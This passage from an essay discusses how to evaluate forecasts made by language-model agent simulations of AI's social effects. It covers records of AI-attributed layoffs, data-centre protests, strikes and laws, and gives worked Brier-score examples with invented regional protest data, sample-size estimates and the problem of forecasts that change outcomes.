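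Official records have the opposite problem. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who file mass-layoff notices to tick a box if automation contributed. More than 160 companies filed in about a year, and none blamed AI. According to the National Law Review, either AI was not causing mass layoffs there or employers were not admitting it. Without any recorded AI layoffs, we can't use these notices to test a forecast of when such layoffs will occur. The notices also miss small cuts. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes rules that cover mass layoffs of 25 or more full-time workers. In July 2026, a Bronx hospital cut 12 nursing jobs, and the nurses' union blamed AI (TechSpot, *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*, 2026).

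California may produce a better record. From July 2027 its employers must disclose mass layoffs caused by AI, and a state department must publish a summary every quarter, according to Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. When one office classifies all the events, the record is more consistent, though not necessarily neutral. Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2025), in *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises*, chose to forecast the US State Department's travel warnings partly because one office issues them all. Staff there told them that political considerations affect some warnings at the margins.

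Evaluators should also check any outcomes they collect from automated trackers. NextChapter's *Goldman Sachs Layoffs December 2026* (2026) reported that Goldman was laying off about 208,000 people, roughly four times its workforce. The site had mistaken the bank's count of layoffs at other companies for layoffs at the bank itself. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents uses AI to write its summaries, such as *Goldman Sachs Plans Layoffs Citing AI-Driven Efficiency* (2025). If one language model codes the outcomes and another forecasts them, both may make the same mistake, and the wrong forecast will count as correct.

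The best-known source on protests against data centres is Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* report counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in three months. Separating cancellations from short delays, which are very different outcomes, requires buying the project-level data. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports that the number of opposition groups had reached 833, across 49 states. "At least one protest in the state this quarter" may therefore be true of most states, and a forecast that always predicted a protest would do well, so counties would be a better unit for the test.

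Coders must also decide what each protest was about. *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S* (Shah, 2026) is about data centres, but it is illustrated with a demonstration in Frederick, Maryland, that the caption describes as a protest against artificial intelligence.

Strikes raise the same difficulty because most involve several demands. New York City nurses went on strike in early 2026, and World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026) complains that their contract gave them no meaningful protection against AI job losses. The site is hostile to the union's leaders, and the complaint doesn't show that automation was a main reason for the strike.

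New laws are the most clearly documented outcome, but each has several dates. California's governor signed the layoff law on 30 September 2026, nine months before it takes effect, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) reports that both houses of New York's legislature passed a bill in June requiring businesses to report AI's effects on hiring. New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) shows that the bill's sponsors were still asking the governor to sign it some time later. A forecast of "a new AI labour law in New York by 30 June" would therefore be correct only if the test counts passage rather than signature.

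| Outcome | Existing records | A workable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs attributed to AI | Challenger's monthly count; California's summaries from 2027 | Count only cuts where the employer names AI in writing, and fix which edition of the count applies |
| Protests against data centres | ACLED, the public protest database; Data Center Watch | Use the organisers' own announcement to decide the cause |
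| Strikes over automation | US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1,000 or more workers); Cornell University's Labor Action Tracker | Count a strike if the union's published demands include limits on automation |
| New AI laws | Legislatures' own websites | Use the date of signature |

I would first test the simulation's forecasts of protests by county, because protests are frequent enough to score the forecasts against and data on them don't depend on what employers admit. Laws would be a good second outcome.

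### Four hundred region-quarters

The foundation's 50 regions over eight quarters make 400 cases. In this invented example, 20 of them (5%) have a protest. The simulation gives a 40% chance to 30 cases, of which 10 have a protest, and a 2% chance to the other 370, of which 10 do. Its Brier score comes from these sums:

| Forecast | Outcome | Cases | Squared gap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Protest | 10 | 0.60² = 0.36 | 3.600 |
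| 40% | No protest | 20 | 0.40² = 0.16 | 3.200 |
| 2% | Protest | 10 | 0.98² = 0.9604 | 9.604 |
| 2% | No protest | 360 | 0.02² = 0.0004 | 0.144 |
| All | | 400 | | 16.548 |

The simulation's score is 16.548/400 = 0.0414. Forecasting the base rate of 5% everywhere gives (20 × 0.95² + 380 × 0.05²)/400 = 19/400 = 0.0475. The simulation's score is about 13% better (1 − 16.548/19).

Accuracy hides this gain. The simulation's probabilities never reach 50%, so it never forecasts "yes", and its accuracy is 95%, the same as always forecasting "no". DARPA's two-thirds rule would have been worse, because it would have excluded the 30 cases at 40% as "no forecast" and left 370 "no" forecasts, 360 of them right, for an accuracy of 97% and a recall of zero.

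Suppose that 20 of the 400 cases follow a quarter with a protest in the same region, and that eight of those 20 have another protest. The other 12 protests are onsets. The "same as last quarter" baseline, which copies the previous quarter's outcome as a flat "yes" or "no", then has 12 misses and 12 false alarms, giving a Brier score of 24/400 = 0.06. This is worse than the "never" baseline, which scores 0.05.

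But a forecaster can improve this baseline by replacing the flat "yes" with probabilities. If records from earlier years show that 40% of protests continue into the next quarter and that 3% of quiet regions see a new one, the forecaster can use those two rates. The resulting forecasts need only a spreadsheet and score 0.0411, slightly better than the simulation of language-model agents. The foundation would have missed this if it had compared the simulation only with the base rate.

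The simulation could still be worth having if it is good at onsets. Its results so far are compatible with two very different simulations, A and B. Their scores on the 380 cases that follow a quiet quarter are:

| | Simulation A | Simulation B | Always 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% forecasts after a quiet quarter | 12 | 22 | none |
| Onsets among them, out of 12 | 2 | 8 | none |
| Brier score on the 380 cases | 0.0318 | 0.0240 | 0.0306 |

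Simulation A mostly identifies regions that are already protesting, and it predicts new protests less accurately than a constant 3% forecast. Simulation B predicts them 22% better than the constant. Both have the same overall score of 0.0414, so the foundation could tell which one it had bought only from the separate score for new protests.

### How many protests are enough

With only 20 protests, a 13% gain over the base rate could easily be luck. The average gain per case is 0.0061, and the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves that average, is about 0.0046. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% worse than the base rate to 32% better.

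Protests followed in 10 of the 30 cases, and 30 cases picked at random would contain only one or two, so the simulation does seem to pick out cases where protests are more likely. Its probabilities may still not be good enough. A 40% forecast beats a 5% forecast only if protests follow more than 22.5% of the time, the midpoint between the two. Ten in 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 17% to 53%, which includes rates below that threshold.

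If the simulation is as good as it looks, the foundation would need about 1,800 region-quarters, with 90 protests, to have an 80% chance of showing that the gain isn't luck. With 45 protests, the chance would be about 50%. At 20 protests every two years, reaching 90 would take nine years. Protests also spread between neighbouring regions, so the cases aren't independent and the real requirement is higher. Adding regions or countries makes more sense than waiting. Working out how many cases it would take to show that simulation B beats the 3% forecast on onsets would require a separate calculation, based on onsets alone.

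Forecasts of rarer events are much harder to test. Soltani and colleagues note that onsets make up about 1% of cases in a standard dataset on armed conflict, so a two-year test may contain none. They recommend rolling the test forward a year at a time, as the Political Instability Task Force did for 1995 to 2004. This gives a statistical model many test periods, but it helps less with a language model, whose training data probably covers most of those years.

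### Human forecasters and statistics

A simulation also has to be worth its cost compared with people and statistical models making the same forecasts. People are cheap to recruit. According to fp21's review, untrained volunteers in one study beat random guessing by 36% in accuracy, and those with an hour's training beat it by 41%. Regional specialists forecast their own region no better than other professionals did, so the foundation doesn't need a panel of experts on data centres.

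A simulation can sometimes be tested against an existing forecast. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI and whether they expect to in six months. Lichtenberg reports that 25.0% now do, 2.3 points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier, and that 28.2% expect to six months from now. Anyone simulating the spread of AI could record a forecast for the same date today and later check whether it was closer than the 28.2%. The test must use the current wording of the question, because the bureau broadened it in November 2025 and older answers aren't comparable. Professional forecasters can also be far off. Economists expected US employers to add 90,000 jobs in November 2026, but the first estimate was a loss of 6,000. The same release lowered the September and October figures by a total of 78,000, so a test should specify whether it uses the first estimate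 or a revised one.

In two studies that fp21 cites, the average of a human forecast and a statistical one was more accurate than either, and equal weights worked best. The foundation can check whether its simulation adds anything by averaging the simulation's forecasts with the baseline's 40% and 3%. The average scores 0.0382 with simulation B, 7% better than the baseline alone, and 0.0400 with A, under 3% better. Even A helps a little, because averaging brings down its exaggerated forecasts for quiet regions.

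### Forecasts that change what happens

Publishing a forecast can invalidate its test by changing the outcome. Suppose a simulation correctly gives each of 30 regions a 40% chance of a protest, so about 12 would have one. Companies building there read the forecast and offer residents cheaper electricity, which prevents half of the protests and leaves six. The simulation's Brier score for those regions is then 0.200, worse than the 0.183 from forecasting the 5% base rate for every region, even though its forecasts were correct when made and helped prevent protests.

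A forecast can also make an event more likely. Campaigners who see a 40% chance of a protest in a county may decide it is a good place to organise one, which would make the forecast look better than it was. This is a particular risk in data-centre politics because companies and campaigners both follow it closely.

Sealing the forecasts until the quarter ends keeps them from influencing the events they predict, but makes them useless until then. A compromise is to release a random half of the warnings and seal the rest. The sealed half measures accuracy, and the difference between the halves measures the effect of publication. But detecting a fall from 40% to 20% in the share of warnings that come true would take about 160 warnings, and nobody should seal a warning of a massacre for the sake of an experiment. For violent events, the evaluator has to accept a score that publication may have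 distorted, and record who saw each forecast and what they did about it.

Measurement can change behaviour too. Once a state publishes a list of employers that replaced workers with AI, some employers will give another reason for their layoffs. A simulation that correctly forecast the number of layoffs caused by AI would then score badly against the reported figures.

### Ten years ahead

Most people who commission these simulations care about horizons much longer than a quarter. Senator Josh Hawley, introducing a bill on AI layoffs, cited projections that AI could push US unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Such a forecast can be checked against only one outcome. Splitting the country into 50 regions doesn't help much. If a fifth of the regions had the forecast event in each five-year period, collecting 90 events would take 45 years, and all the regions would share the same recessions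 and the same new AI models. Starting a new five-year forecast every quarter also adds little, because forecasts made three months apart cover mostly the same period.

Even a long test might miss the conditions that matter. Goldman forecasts that AI could displace one worker in 11, and expects most of the layoffs to come in the next recession, because companies have tended to wait for downturns to automate (Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If that is right, a simulation could score well through several years of growth without being tested on the period it was built to forecast. Statistical models and expert judgment have the same weakness, because there is no data on, or experience of, an economy where AI does most office work.

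Short tests can still check some of what a long-range forecast needs, such as whether the simulated people react sensibly to AI news that the language model hasn't read, whether protests spread from place to place as they do in reality, and whether a society of agents forecasts better than a single prompt to the model. Modellers could also fit a simulation to the industries least exposed to AI and use it to forecast the most exposed ones, since AI use is already above 60% among computing and publishing firms, against 25% of all workplaces. But a programmer who loses a job today can look for work in industries that AI has barely touched, and nobody can test what happens when those industries change too.

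Failing a short-term test is more informative than passing one, because the near future is mostly like the present and even a bad simulation will often pass. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a simulation would be a good guide to the 2030s. Suppose also that a good simulation would pass the test 90% of the time and a bad one 60% of the time. A pass would raise the reviewer's confidence only to 60%, while a failure would lower it to 20%.

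Designers can make a long-range forecast easier to check by stating what it implies for earlier years. If a simulation forecasts 15% unemployment in 2031, its designers can record its figures for 2027 and 2028 now. If those figures are wrong, users will know years before 2031. Unemployment could still reach 15% in 2031, but the designers would have to explain what they now expect and record that as well.

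Governments that give up on long-range simulation usually turn to scenario planning, in which officials imagine several futures and prepare for each. There is little evidence that this works either, which fp21 attributes partly to practitioners' lack of interest in testing it. Simulations at least produce numbers that can be scored against what happens. A funder could require every chart that projects into the 2030s to state the longest horizon at which the simulation has beaten its baselines. No current project on AI's effects could report one yet.
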